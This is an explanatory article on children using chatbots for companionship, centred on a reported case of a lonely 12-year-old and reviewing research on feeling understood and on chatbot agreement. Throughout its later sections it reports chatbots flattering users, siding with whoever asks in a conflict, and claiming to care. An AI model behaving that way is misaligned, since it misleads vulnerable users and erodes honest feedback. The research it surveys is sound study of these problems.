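# Madelyn, 12, and her chatbot friend: the case in the Wall Street Journal's September 2026 report on the UNC survey

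## What was reported about Madelyn and the UNC survey

The chatbots discussed here are programs that converse in ordinary language using large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Children use them for homework and information, and some also talk to them for company, which is called companionship use. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported on a University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) survey that linked companionship use among middle schoolers, roughly ages 11 to 14, to loneliness, anxiety and depression. In the same article, Mileva Repasky described her 12-year-old daughter, Madelyn.

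Searches did not find the article, the survey, or a UNC paper or press release about the survey. The facts below about Madelyn and the survey come from a short summary of the article and have not been checked against the original.

### The mother's account

According to Repasky, Madelyn was lonely and spent her daily iPad time with a chatbot that "understood" and agreed with her. She declined her friends' FaceTime calls. Repasky then cut off internet access and arranged in-person meetups.

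Loneliness is the distress of having less social contact than one wants, or poorer contact, so a girl can be lonely even when friends are calling her. It differs from being alone, since a child may be perfectly content to spend an afternoon by herself.

The summary puts "understood" in quotation marks but doesn't make clear who chose the word. If Madelyn said it to her mother, it describes how the conversations felt to her. It could also be Repasky's interpretation as a parent, in which case the quotation marks may signal doubt. Whether the chatbot agreed with Madelyn is easier to establish, since anyone with the chat history could check.

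Nobody in the summary says that Madelyn was seeking validation, meaning repeated confirmation that her feelings or views were right. One could infer this motive because the chatbot agreed with her and she kept going back, but the summary includes no statement from her about why she liked it.

A good deal else is missing, though the full article may supply some of it:

- the chatbot's name, and what Madelyn and the chatbot talked about
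- how long her daily iPad time lasted, and for how many weeks or months the habit had run
- whether she was lonely before it began
- whether she turned down every call or only some
- whether Repasky cut off the whole household's internet or only Madelyn's
- Madelyn's own account, and how she fared afterwards

The kind of chatbot matters too. Some are general assistants that a child can treat as a friend. Others are companion chatbots, which developers build to seem human in voice, personality and conversational style. *Are AI chatbots safe for kids*, a guide on the American Academy of Pediatrics' website for parents, warns that companion chatbots can seem "almost alive or like a trusted friend", especially to children. The minimum age on most of the popular apps is 13, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who our children talk to at night* (2026), a blog post on recent surveys of young people.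 Madelyn was 12, but without the product's name it is unclear whether she was below its age limit.

### The UNC survey

The summary gives only one finding from the survey, that middle schoolers' use of chatbots for companionship was associated with loneliness, anxiety and depression. It omits the number of students, their exact ages, the survey dates, the wording of the questions, the scales used for the three conditions and the size of each association.

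Those omissions limit what readers can conclude from the result. "Use for companionship" could mean one curious conversation or an hour every evening. "Depression" in a school survey usually means a score on a symptom questionnaire, not a diagnosis. A large enough sample will also reveal differences between groups that are too small to notice in any one child. The summary does not identify Madelyn as one of the students surveyed. She is the right age, but her story is an illustration alongside the survey, and an association across many students cannot establish what caused her loneliness.

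The direction of the finding is easier to believe because other researchers have found much the same thing. The closest match comes from the JED Foundation, a youth mental health organization that surveyed more than 5,500 middle and high school students. According to Nonalgorithmic, students who turned to AI for companionship, or while they were struggling, reported more loneliness, anxiety and depression, and less resilience. JED's researchers call this an association, not proof that chatbots do harm, because children who are already struggling may be more likely to use one.

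A much larger Canadian study had similar findings, though it focused on advice rather than company. Between May 2025 and March 2026, 39,761 students in grades 4 through 12 filled out questionnaires in four Ontario school boards. The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* reports that 8,408 of them, about 21%, had asked a chatbot for help with their feelings or for advice about relationships. Those students were significantly more likely to have serious emotional problems, to feel isolated and to doubt that they mattered to others. The university describes the habit as a possible sign of distress, which is more careful than calling it the cause.

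### How common such use is

Estimates of how many children use chatbots vary widely depending on what researchers count. The broadest figure for Madelyn's age group comes from an October 2026 survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and technology. The survey, covered in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), found that nearly half of children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or AI companion, and that the share was nearly three in four by age 13. These totals include any child who has used a chatbot even once, such as for help with fractions, so they don't measure how many children befriend one.

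In JED's figures, 81% of students used AI in some form, 57% used it when they felt sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed, and 12% used it for friendship or companionship. News summaries can combine these uses. *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026) reported that four out of five teens were using chatbots for schoolwork and emotional support. That is about the share of JED's students who used AI at all, but far above the 57% who used it for emotional support and the 12% who used it for companionship.

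NPR interviewed a 15-year-old in Texas who kept asking a chatbot the night before a chemistry test whether he would be okay. He was using the chatbot under stress but didn't necessarily think of it as a friend, which shows why the middle category is so much bigger than the last.

The estimates differ even for emotional support. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) put the share at 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21, up from 13.1% a year earlier but only about a third of JED's 57%. RAND's sample included older people, and it asked about seeking "advice or help" when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, whereas JED's figure, as reported, covers any use of AI while in such a mood. The difference in wording probably explains much of the gap.

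Many children near Madelyn's age already ask chatbots personal questions. In an earlier survey, Common Sense Media's *New youth research identifies signs of AI dependency*, 42% of 9-to-12-year-olds used AI for advice about their health or body. Questions about one's body are private, but they are still requests for information.

Madelyn's habit, as her mother described it, would place her among the 12% of students in JED's survey who talked to a chatbot for company. That figure combines middle and high schoolers and doesn't show how often they talked to one. Daily users like Madelyn can only be part of the 12%, and none of these surveys reports how many 12-year-olds use a chatbot for company every day. Parents may not know about such use, since most young people in RAND's survey who had turned to chatbots for help said they had told no one.

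## Why a chatbot can seem to understand a child

### What feeling understood means

The word "understood" has been used about Madelyn's chatbot. Psychologists have studied the feeling of being understood for decades, mostly in couples and friends. They call it perceived responsiveness, the belief that someone else understands you, values you and cares what happens to you. In *Steps toward the ripening of relationship science*, the psychologist Harry Reis (2007) traces the idea to a model of intimacy he published with Phil Shaver in 1988.

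In other models, intimacy meant self-disclosure, or telling someone private things. Reis and Shaver thought this left out the listener, who may respond to a secret with indifference. In their model, two people grow closer because of how the listener responds. A supportive response leaves the speaker believing that the listener knows what matters about her, values it, and will help if she needs help.

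The name includes the word "perceived" because such beliefs can be wrong, since nobody has direct access to a friend's thoughts. According to Reis, people's sense of having support predicts their well-being better than the support others actually give them. Real regard still matters because, between people, it usually produces the perception. When Reis and a colleague studied married couples, one spouse's good opinion made the other happier only to the extent that the other felt it.

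A chatbot can produce the perception without the regard. It helps, then, to keep apart three things that people run together when they say that a chatbot understands a child:

- the feeling, which is a fact about the child and which she can report
- an accurate grasp of what she said, which anyone can check by comparing her message with the reply
- actual care, meaning that someone minds what happens to her and would do something about it

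Current chatbots often accurately grasp the words on the screen, but they have no access to whatever happened at school before Madelyn started typing. Even De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), who are enthusiastic about companion chatbots, write in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that such systems cannot feel concern and can only generate language that gives an impression of empathy.

### How a chat produces the feeling

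If a child types that her day was awful because her project group ignored her ideas, the chatbot replies within seconds. Such a fast reply is easy to mistake for attention, since a person would have had to stop everything else to answer that quickly. But speed can also reveal that the reply comes from a machine. When De Freitas and colleagues wanted some participants to think they were chatting with a human, they delayed each reply in proportion to its length and displayed a notice that "Jessie" was writing.

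The chatbot's reply, that feeling ignored is the worst, slightly rephrases what the child said. A restatement shows that the message was received, and even a very simple program can produce one. The early chatbot Eliza used simple rules to turn users' statements into questions, and people often spent hours telling it their secrets, according to PsyPost.

The chatbot may also name an emotion the child didn't mention. If a child describes being ignored, for example, it may reply that this must have hurt. This can feel like insight, but it is a safe guess because being ignored hurts nearly everyone.

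Remembered details are more persuasive because they seem to be about her in particular, but the way a chatbot remembers them can be simple. In one of the chatbots built by De Freitas and colleagues, the language model summarized what it had learned about the user after every ten messages from that person, in no more than 200 words. The program then included the summary in later conversations. A chatbot with one stored line about a spelling test can ask on Friday how the test went.

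*Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026), a review of 35 studies, describes children who tested a chatbot's loyalty by checking whether it remembered things. Some grew frustrated when it forgot.

A chatbot can also express warmth in the first person, with sentences like "I care" and "I'm proud of you". Unlike restating and remembering, which concern the child, these sentences make claims about the chatbot. They give her the belief that somebody will be there for her, a part of Reis's definition that good listening alone can't supply. The chatbot's constant availability makes these claims more believable. Within the limits of iPad time, it can roughly keep a promise to listen at any hour, which no 12-year-old friend could do.

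A child can feel understood without getting good advice. Jayathilake and Ma found that children often cared more about being heard than about the quality of the answer. A chatbot that merely agrees with a child, a tendency researchers call sycophancy, may leave her feeling as understood as one that replies accurately.

### Seeing a mind in the program

A child who takes these cues as signs of a listener is anthropomorphizing, which means attributing a mind to something that isn't human. *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025) treats a child's beliefs that a chatbot can see, hear, know, feel or decide as separate parts of anthropomorphism. A child can hold some of these beliefs without the others, so a girl might be sure that a chatbot knows her but doubt that it feels anything.

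Jayathilake and Ma organize their review around a theory by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues, which gives three reasons why people treat non-human things as people. People know humans best, so they use that knowledge to interpret anything that behaves a little like a human. Treating a thing as a person also makes it easier to predict, and people want company. All three reasons apply to chatbots, even those without a human face. In ten of the studies, children treated explicitly non-human characters as social partners, including a tree, an emu and a lagoon. Jayathilake and Ma conclude that conversation alone may be enough to produce this effect, in which case giving an app a robot's face would do little to prevent it.

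Telling children that a chatbot is a program doesn't reliably stop them from treating it like a person. Eight of the studies found what the review calls dual consciousness, in which a child correctly explains that humans programmed the chatbot, then asks about its favorite color or whether it is happy. Jayathilake and Ma regard this as a willing suspension of disbelief, much as a child might play along with a puppet. Twelve, Madelyn's age, was the age the studies covered most often. But most of the chatbots were educational, and most of the studies were short, many of them a single session. The studies therefore captured first reactions, which may differ from those of a child who has talked to the same chatbot every day for months.

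Unmet social needs should strengthen the tendency, because a person without company has more to gain from finding it in a machine. Epley and colleagues tested this in three studies in *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (2008). People who were chronically lonely, or whom the researchers had made to feel lonely, were more inclined to see human qualities in things like gadgets and pets or to believe in God. Reminding people of their relationships seems to weaken the tendency, according to evidence cited in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*.

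The evidence on chronic loneliness has since weakened. Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests of whether lonelier people anthropomorphize gadgets, pets and supernatural beings more, and reported insufficient evidence that they do. They looked at correlations, so making someone feel lonely might still have an effect. But loneliness may not make a child more likely to see a mind in a chatbot.

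GeekWire cites survey figures in which a third of children who use chatbots say that chatting with one feels like talking to a friend, rising to half among vulnerable children. This is a loose measure of whether children feel understood.

### The experiment with two transcripts

The most direct evidence for Madelyn's age group comes from Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*. They preregistered their experiment, meaning they filed their plan publicly in advance. They recruited 284 parent-child pairs in the United States through an online research platform. The children were 11 to 15, with an average age of 13, and 94% had already used a chatbot.

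Every parent and child read two short conversations, in random order, in which a middle schooler tells a chatbot that a project group ignored the student's ideas. The researchers generated both with GPT-4.5 and kept their lengths close, at 175 and 179 words. In the relational version, the chatbot speaks warmly in the first person and ends with "I've got your back no matter what happens." In the transparent version, it is supportive but says that AI doesn't experience feelings and talks about what "many students" go through. Both chatbots encourage the student to raise the matter with the group.

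When asked which chatbot they would rather use, 66.8% of the adolescents chose the relational one, 13.8% chose the transparent one and 19.4% liked both equally. Parents choosing for their child were more cautious, with 53.4% choosing the relational chatbot, 28.8% the transparent one and 17.8% both. These percentages exclude anyone who was unsure or wanted neither chatbot, including 27 adolescents who wanted neither. With those adolescents counted, the relational share among adolescents drops to about 60%.

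The adolescents also rated each chatbot from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likability | 4.39 | 3.78 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 |

Closeness showed by far the strongest effect. Kim and colleagues conclude that the children found the two styles similarly helpful, because the difference was not statistically significant. That conclusion goes further than the result supports, since failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there is none. The raw gap in helpfulness (0.41) was also larger than the gap in trust (0.31), which they count as real.

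The adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot were having a somewhat harder time. On scales where 50 is average and most people score between 40 and 60, their family relationships scored 46.6, against 51.9 for those who preferred the transparent style. Their anxiety (51.3 against 44.9) and stress (55.8 against 51.6) were higher. Their peer relationships scored about 4 points below those of adolescents who liked both chatbots. Depressive symptoms showed no clear difference. The scores for family, friends and depression reflect parents' views, because parents supplied them.

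The measure closest to loneliness, a social isolation scale that the adolescents filled in themselves, gave one of the weaker results. Those who preferred the relational style scored a little higher, but no two groups differed reliably once Kim and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Distress was linked to a liking for warm chatbots, but as with the JED survey, either could lead to the other.

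The participants also read a transcript of a chatbot comforting someone else instead of talking to it themselves. The chatbot had nothing of theirs to understand, and none of the ratings were about understanding. The experiment shows which style appeals to children at first sight, but not how that appeal changes over weeks of daily use.

The transcripts differed in content as well as style. The student in the relational transcript says that being ignored made them feel unimportant, while the student in the transparent one worries about seeming annoying. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that differences in perceived warmth or sophistication may have contributed to the results.

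### Three replies about lunch

An invented example shows how feeling, grasp and care can separate. A girl writes: "Nobody sat with me at lunch today."

A relational chatbot might answer, "Oh no, that must have felt so lonely! You're a great person to sit with, and I'm always here for you." The reply names an emotion, compliments her and promises support, so it covers every part of Reis's definition. But she may have been angry or embarrassed instead of lonely. The chatbot has no information about what she is like at lunch, and it cannot sit with her tomorrow.

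A transparent chatbot might answer, "Sitting alone can be upsetting. AI doesn't have feelings, but many students find it helps to ask someone the day before." The answer is accurate and the suggestion is sensible, but it reads like a leaflet, and a child who wanted sympathy might stop reading at the second sentence.

Two hours later a friend answers, "omg sorry i was at the dentist. sit with us tomorrow." Now the girl knows that her friend was away at lunch and wasn't avoiding her, and she has somewhere to sit the next day. A stranger scoring the three replies for empathy might well put this one last, because the friend doesn't name an emotion or restate what the girl said. It is also the least dependable of the three, since a different friend might have written "lol" or not replied at all.

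### Feeling heard and loneliness in adults

De Freitas and colleagues ran several experiments to test whether the feeling helps lonely people. All the participants were adults, with an average age of around 40.

In one experiment, each person spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion or another person, using YouTube, or doing nothing. Loneliness scores fell by about 7 points in both chat groups. YouTube made no reliable difference, and the people who did nothing ended up lonelier. The groups were small, with 54 people in the chatbot group and 46 in the human one. The human partner was a stranger taking part in the same paid study, and a stranger is much easier for a chatbot to match than a friend.

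In another experiment, people chatted with the companion for 15 minutes a day over a week. Their loneliness averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it, so much of the relief must have worn off between sessions. A comparison group that only answered the daily questions also grew less lonely over the week. The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), calls the reductions "momentary". They may not lead to lasting relief, since in a two-week trial described in UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, a supportive chatbot did no better than a daily journal entry.

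In the experiment most relevant to the word "understood", 1,381 adults were each given one of three chatbots, all running on the language model GPT-4. Jessie, the companion, was instructed to be caring and friendly, while an assistant was instructed to be formal and unemotional. The third handled only grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Participants then rated how far they felt heard, from 0 to 100, using statements such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes".

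Jessie scored 70.6 for making users feel heard, the assistant 24.9 and the restricted chatbot 11.5. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 with the assistant, and didn't reliably change with the restricted chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues estimated that feeling heard explained at least twice as much of Jessie's advantage as the chatbot's perceived performance, which includes things like keeping track of the conversation.

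Participants felt nearly three times as heard by Jessie as by the assistant. Both used the same model, so the difference came from new instructions, a name and a few on-screen labels. That finding is solid, but the evidence that feeling heard explains the drop in loneliness is weaker. Participants rated both after the chat, and someone whose mood had improved might have answered every question more favorably.

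It is unknown how far any of this applies to a 12-year-old. A child is still learning what to expect from a friend and lacks the decades of friendships that a 40-year-old can compare with Jessie. De Freitas told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that chatbots aimed at younger people would need careful prompting and perhaps regulation.

### Real comfort and a missing listener

A child who feels better after a chat has real relief, even though a program wrote the words. People also take comfort from diaries and songs. Jessie's users knew they were talking to an AI and still felt heard. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people felt about equally heard by the AI and by humans when the researchers labeled each reply truthfully.

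According to figures GeekWire cites, one in eight child users, and nearly one in four vulnerable ones, say they talk to a chatbot because they have no one else. For these children, the adults who sat for 15 minutes doing nothing might be a fair comparison.

The opposing view is that a child is misled about what she is talking to. In Reis's account, feeling cared for includes expecting the other person to act when help is needed. A child who expects that of a chatbot is mistaken, and she may therefore tell the chatbot about lunch but not tell anyone who could sit with her. Companies have encouraged this mistake. De Freitas and colleagues quote an advertisement that describes the companion app Replika as "here to make you feel HEARD, because it genuinely cares about you". Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, accept that such apps may ease loneliness but argue that they exploit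 it and turn intimacy into a product.

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* suggests that people also care who is answering them. If adults prefer a human even when they think the AI's wording is better, a child may too, but she can't act on that preference if she is confused about which one is answering.

Many 12-year-olds surely know that a chatbot is a program, but that doesn't settle what they expect when it writes that it cares. Some children in Jayathilake and Ma's review knew they were talking to a program and still went on to ask whether it was happy.

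Both views can be right, because the feeling can comfort a child even if the chatbot's care is a deception. They conflict only if the comfort depends on believing that the care is real, and the adults' relief suggests that it doesn't have to. Kim's adolescents felt less close to the chatbot that disclaimed feelings, but that chatbot was also cooler in tone, so the experiment can't separate the effect of honesty from the effect of tone. Neither team tested a chatbot that responds warmly and makes no claims about itself. Such a chatbot might write to the girl who sat alone, "That sounds like a hard lunch. Was it just today, or has it been happening for a while?"

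## Agreement and the search for validation

A chatbot can acknowledge that a child is upset without taking her side against anyone, for example by replying "That sounds like a hard lunch." Madelyn's mother says the chatbot agreed with her daughter, and how much that should worry a parent depends on what it agreed with.

### Feelings and verdicts

Suppose a girl tells a chatbot that her best friend chose someone else for a science project. The chatbot could reply that it makes sense to be hurt, or that she is right and her friend treated her badly. People call both replies validating because both treat her reaction as reasonable. The girl knows whether she is hurt, but whether her friend treated her badly depends on facts she may not have, such as whether the teacher assigned the pairs, and the chatbot has only her side of the story.

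Chatbot replies easily move from validating a user's feelings to judging someone else's behavior. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, quote DeepSeek's reply to someone who disliked a best friend's closeness to an ex-boyfriend. DeepSeek called it "perfectly normal and valid" to feel upset or betrayed, and added that the friend was breaking an unspoken code. A person can feel upset even if the friend did nothing wrong, but the word "betrayed" implies that she did.

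Klem and Peters used ELEPHANT, a test by Myra Cheng of Stanford University and her colleagues. It draws on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The test scores four habits separately:

- validation, or affirming the user's perspective or behavior
- indirectness, or softening criticism and guidance
- framing, or accepting the user's description of the situation without question
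- moral sycophancy, or siding with the user in a conflict whichever side the user is on

Cheng's team accept that validation, indirectness and framing can each be appropriate. Moral sycophancy is harder to excuse. In one pair of prompts, a 15-year-old asks whether it was wrong to get mad at their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. A chatbot that tells both they weren't wrong is agreeing with whoever is asking. The test allows only two answers, though, so a chatbot can't reply that both have a point.

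### Asking again and again

Wanting validation is normal. A child who asks a friend "Was that mean of me?" may want to know, and might accept a yes. In the 1990s, the psychologist Thomas Joiner and his colleagues began studying a narrower pattern, excessive reassurance-seeking, in which a person keeps asking whether others care about her even after they have said they do.

Joiner's account builds on the psychologist James Coyne's 1976 theory of how depressed people and those around them affect one another. For example, a girl wonders whether her friend really likes her, so she asks, and the friend says of course. She feels better for a while, then starts to suspect that the friend was only being polite, so she asks again. Eventually the friend tires of the question and becomes short with her, which gives her a real reason for doubt.

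In 2008 the psychologists Lisa Starr and Joanne Davila combined the available studies and found a correlation of 0.32 between reassurance-seeking and depression. The correlation between reassurance-seeking and rejection by other people was only 0.14, so the evidence is weaker for the part of this cycle in which friends get fed up and pull away.

A chatbot changes the cycle because it keeps answering however often a child asks. That could spare her the rejection, but it could also remove the one thing that would have made her stop asking. A chatbot's reassurance is also easy to discount, since a child can guess that it would write the same to anybody. Whether chatbots calm the cycle or speed it up in children is an open question. The Texas 15-year-old who kept asking a chatbot whether he would be okay was doing something similar on a small scale, but a nervous evening before a chemistry test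 is very different from Joiner's pattern.

Chatbots don't have to supply the reassurance. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) compared how six commercial models responded to users who wanted approval for a premature decision. One of them, Claude Opus, declined to tell a distressed user "good choice" and asked whether the user wanted to go somewhere or to escape from where they were. It suggested that exhaustion might be behind the wish for approval, a possibility that a friend's "of course" would leave unaddressed. The reply scored 9.4 out of 100 for encouragement. Opus was the only one of the six that grew more cautious when the user was distressed.

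### Why chatbots tend to agree

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it so that people like its answers, a stage known as post-training. In a common method, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer uses those choices to build a preference model, a second program that predicts which answer a person would choose, and then adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well. If the raters even slightly favor answers that agree with them, the preference model learns to score such answers higher, and training rewards the chatbot for agreeing even though nobody instructed it to flatter.

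*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested this explanation. All five AI assistants in the study were sycophantic across four kinds of writing task. Existing records of people's choices showed that people were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Sharma and colleagues concluded that human preferences were probably part of the cause.

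In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of it praising poor ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. It later added that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, cites a document that records the withdrawal and a training signal that targets sycophancy.

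Ratings don't fully explain why chatbots agree with users. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of openly available models, some from before post-training and some from after it. A claim such as "I think the answer is B" placed before the question swayed even the models that hadn't been through post-training. Those models mostly kept their answer, however, when a user objected afterwards with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every model that had been through post-training gave in to such objections more often than the version it came from. So models learn to defer to a user's claims from the text they are first trained on, and become more likely to back down under protest during post-training. The questions were about facts, so the results are an imperfect guide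 to a chat about friends, but a child who answers "no, she WAS being mean" is also objecting to an answer the chatbot has already given.

People don't always enjoy more agreement. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) notes that the effect of agreement on trust depends on the task and on how the chatbot expresses it. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated replies at five levels, from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Heavy flattery made replies seem less warm in most situations. But when the situation was a conflict in a personal relationship, the most extreme replies seemed warmer again, perhaps because people took them as support. If children react the same way, they may welcome flattery most when they are upset about a friend.

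### Measurements from 2026

Early tests of sycophancy mostly checked whether a chatbot would abandon a correct fact, and recent models do well on them. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports sycophancy rates at or close to zero on such tests for GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On ELEPHANT, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the user's framing in half of its answers, though the sample was only ten prompts.

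In a much larger test, Klem and Peters collected 57,000 responses from ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and compared the websites that the public uses with the direct connections that programmers use. In a review of 113 sycophancy studies, 96% had relied mainly on the programmers' version. But a child with an iPad uses the consumer version, to which companies often add their own instructions.

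The consumer versions were generally more sycophantic. In the most extreme comparison, the odds of a sycophantic answer were 7.56 times as high. DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern on moral sycophancy. It told both sides of the same conflict that they were not in the wrong in 82.3% of cases through the programmers' connection and 43% on its website. In those cases, both parties could have come away believing they were in the right.

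Each test was a single message in a new conversation, so the results don't cover what happens after weeks of daily chats. They do suggest that published figures, most of which come from the programmers' version, may understate how much chatbots agree with children.

More capable models are not automatically less sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini models and found almost identical sycophancy scores for Gemini 2.0 Flash (1.43) and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview (1.42). A single direct instruction had a larger effect, cutting the average score from 2.21 to 1.16. A developer could therefore make a children's chatbot much less agreeable without waiting for a better model.

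### Agreement after a quarrel

The best-known study of how such agreement affects people is *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). *Science* published a later version in March 2026.

The researchers first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done. According to Stanford News' *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), the models endorsed users 49% more often than people did, across general advice questions and 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong. The figure makes sense as a gap in percentage points, because people had endorsed none of those Reddit users and a percentage increase over zero is undefined. It also matches the average of two gaps in the 2025 preprint, 47 points on the advice questions and 51 on the Reddit posts. People endorsed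 the user in 39% of the advice questions, so on this reading the models did so in about 86%.

That rate covers only replies that clearly took a side, which for the typical model meant 885 of 3,027 advice questions. Cheng and colleagues tried several ways of counting the other replies and report that the models still endorsed users far more than people did. The people in the comparison were strangers on Reddit and professional advice columnists, and a friend would probably be more lenient than either.

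Cheng and colleagues then tested the effect on users in two experiments. In the preprint, 804 adults imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas taken from Reddit and read a chatbot's verdict that they were or weren't in the wrong. Another 800 discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat their behavior as either justified or unjustified. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sycophantic AI tells users they're right 49% more than humans do* that the published version has 1,605 people in the imagined dilemmas.

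The preprint reports these differences between people who got the agreeable chatbot and people who got the critical one:

| Average rating | Imagined dilemma | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction of being right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Trust in its morals | 6% higher | 9% higher |
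| Quality of its responses | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

The effects on people's own conflicts are more realistic but smaller. Conviction rose by about one point on a seven-point scale, and willingness to apologize, make amends or change fell by half a point. Participants answered the questionnaire straight after the chat, so their answers don't show whether anyone actually apologized less. The 13% is also a difference in average ratings, though Quiroz-Gutierrez describes it as 13% more people.

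The participants considered the two chatbots equally objective, perhaps partly because the agreeable one seldom told users outright that they were right. In an example from Stanford News, a user had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed. The model replied that the behavior, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. People can spot sycophancy when researchers ask about it directly. Participants in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) rated chatbots designed to be sycophantic as far more sycophantic than the others. People may therefore notice that a chatbot is siding with them and still think its judgment is fair.

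The main weakness of the live experiment is that the other chatbot was instructed to regard the user's behavior as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the gap between the two groups combines the effects of agreement and criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) also used a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Over three weeks of conversations, users of their agreeable chatbot were more certain of their views than users of a challenging one, but not reliably more certain than users of the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single agreeable conversation about a conflict didn't make people blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did. Some of the effect in the Cheng study may therefore have come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves.

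In the three-week study, users of the agreeable chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group, rating them 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70. When another 500 people tried all three styles, 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable chatbot. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were about as likely as people who chose the other styles to say that their chosen chatbot gave the most useful advice.

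Warning people about the problem doesn't seem to solve it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 adults discuss a real conflict with an agreeable chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the chat saying that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot, but it didn't reliably make them less sure that they were right or more willing to make amends. Those who saw it also felt just as understood. If a parent tells a child that "it agrees with everybody", the child may accept this and still be just as persuaded by the chatbot.

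All these participants were adults, with average ages of about 38 and 36 in the preprint's two experiments. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments with children. Kim's experiment with 11-to-15-year-olds comes closest in age, but it compared a warm style with a plain one, and neither chatbot told the student that the project group was wrong. A 12-year-old might be easier to sway than a 36-year-old because she has had less practice at judging quarrels. But she might also be more used to adults contradicting her, and so quicker to notice a lack of disagreement.

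Some young people notice that chatbots agree with them. Ganesh Nair, an 18-year-old from Arkansas interviewed by Fortune (2025), complained that in a conversation with AI "you are always right." He had once found this appealing but now wanted to use AI less.

### Friends who agree too much

If too much agreement is harmful, human friendships often have the same problem. The psychologist Amanda Rose introduced the term co-rumination in 2002 for two friends' habit of discussing the same problems over and over, speculating about them and dwelling on how bad they feel. For example, two girls might spend an evening trying to work out what a third meant by "fine", confirming each other's suspicions without suggesting that they ask her.

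Rose and her colleagues later followed 813 students in grades 3 through 9 for six months. Co-rumination predicted closer friendships for both boys and girls, but for girls it also predicted more symptoms of depression and anxiety. The same conversations could bring a girl closer to her friend, which was a real gain, and also leave her more troubled, so her enjoyment of them isn't evidence of either benefit or harm.

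Holding a chatbot to the standard of a wise and candid friend is unfair when the alternative is another 12-year-old, who may well say that everyone in the group is horrible. A chatbot could do better than that friend if its developer trained it to ask what else "fine" might have meant.

But friends have limits that chatbots lack. A friend gets bored or has to go to dinner, and she may like the girl they are complaining about. She also has problems of her own to talk about. A child can go over the same grievance with a chatbot for as long as her screen time lasts, but she doesn't get the closer friendship that Rose found alongside the symptoms.

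### The parents who liked Troodi

In January 2025, the Wall Street Journal published a story about parents who were pleased that a chatbot validated their children. *A Mental-Health Chatbot Becomes Children's Confidant* (Jargon, 2025) describes Troodi, a mental-health chatbot built into Troomi phones for children. Taylee Johnson, a 14-year-old near Nashville, had told it about her move to a new neighborhood, the friends she left behind and an upcoming science test.

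Troodi replied that she was dealing with a lot and that it was understandable for such changes to cause stress. Taylee said the chatbot validated her feelings and was available even when her parents were asleep. Her mother, Amber Johnson, said she and her daughter were close, "but Troodi says things in a way that she accepts." Other parents told Jargon that the chatbot's advice on stress and conflict was similar to their own.

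The quoted reply agrees that moving house is stressful, which validates Taylee's feeling without criticizing anyone else. If she had complained about a friend in her old neighborhood, the reply would have been a better test of whether Troodi also endorses judgments of other people.

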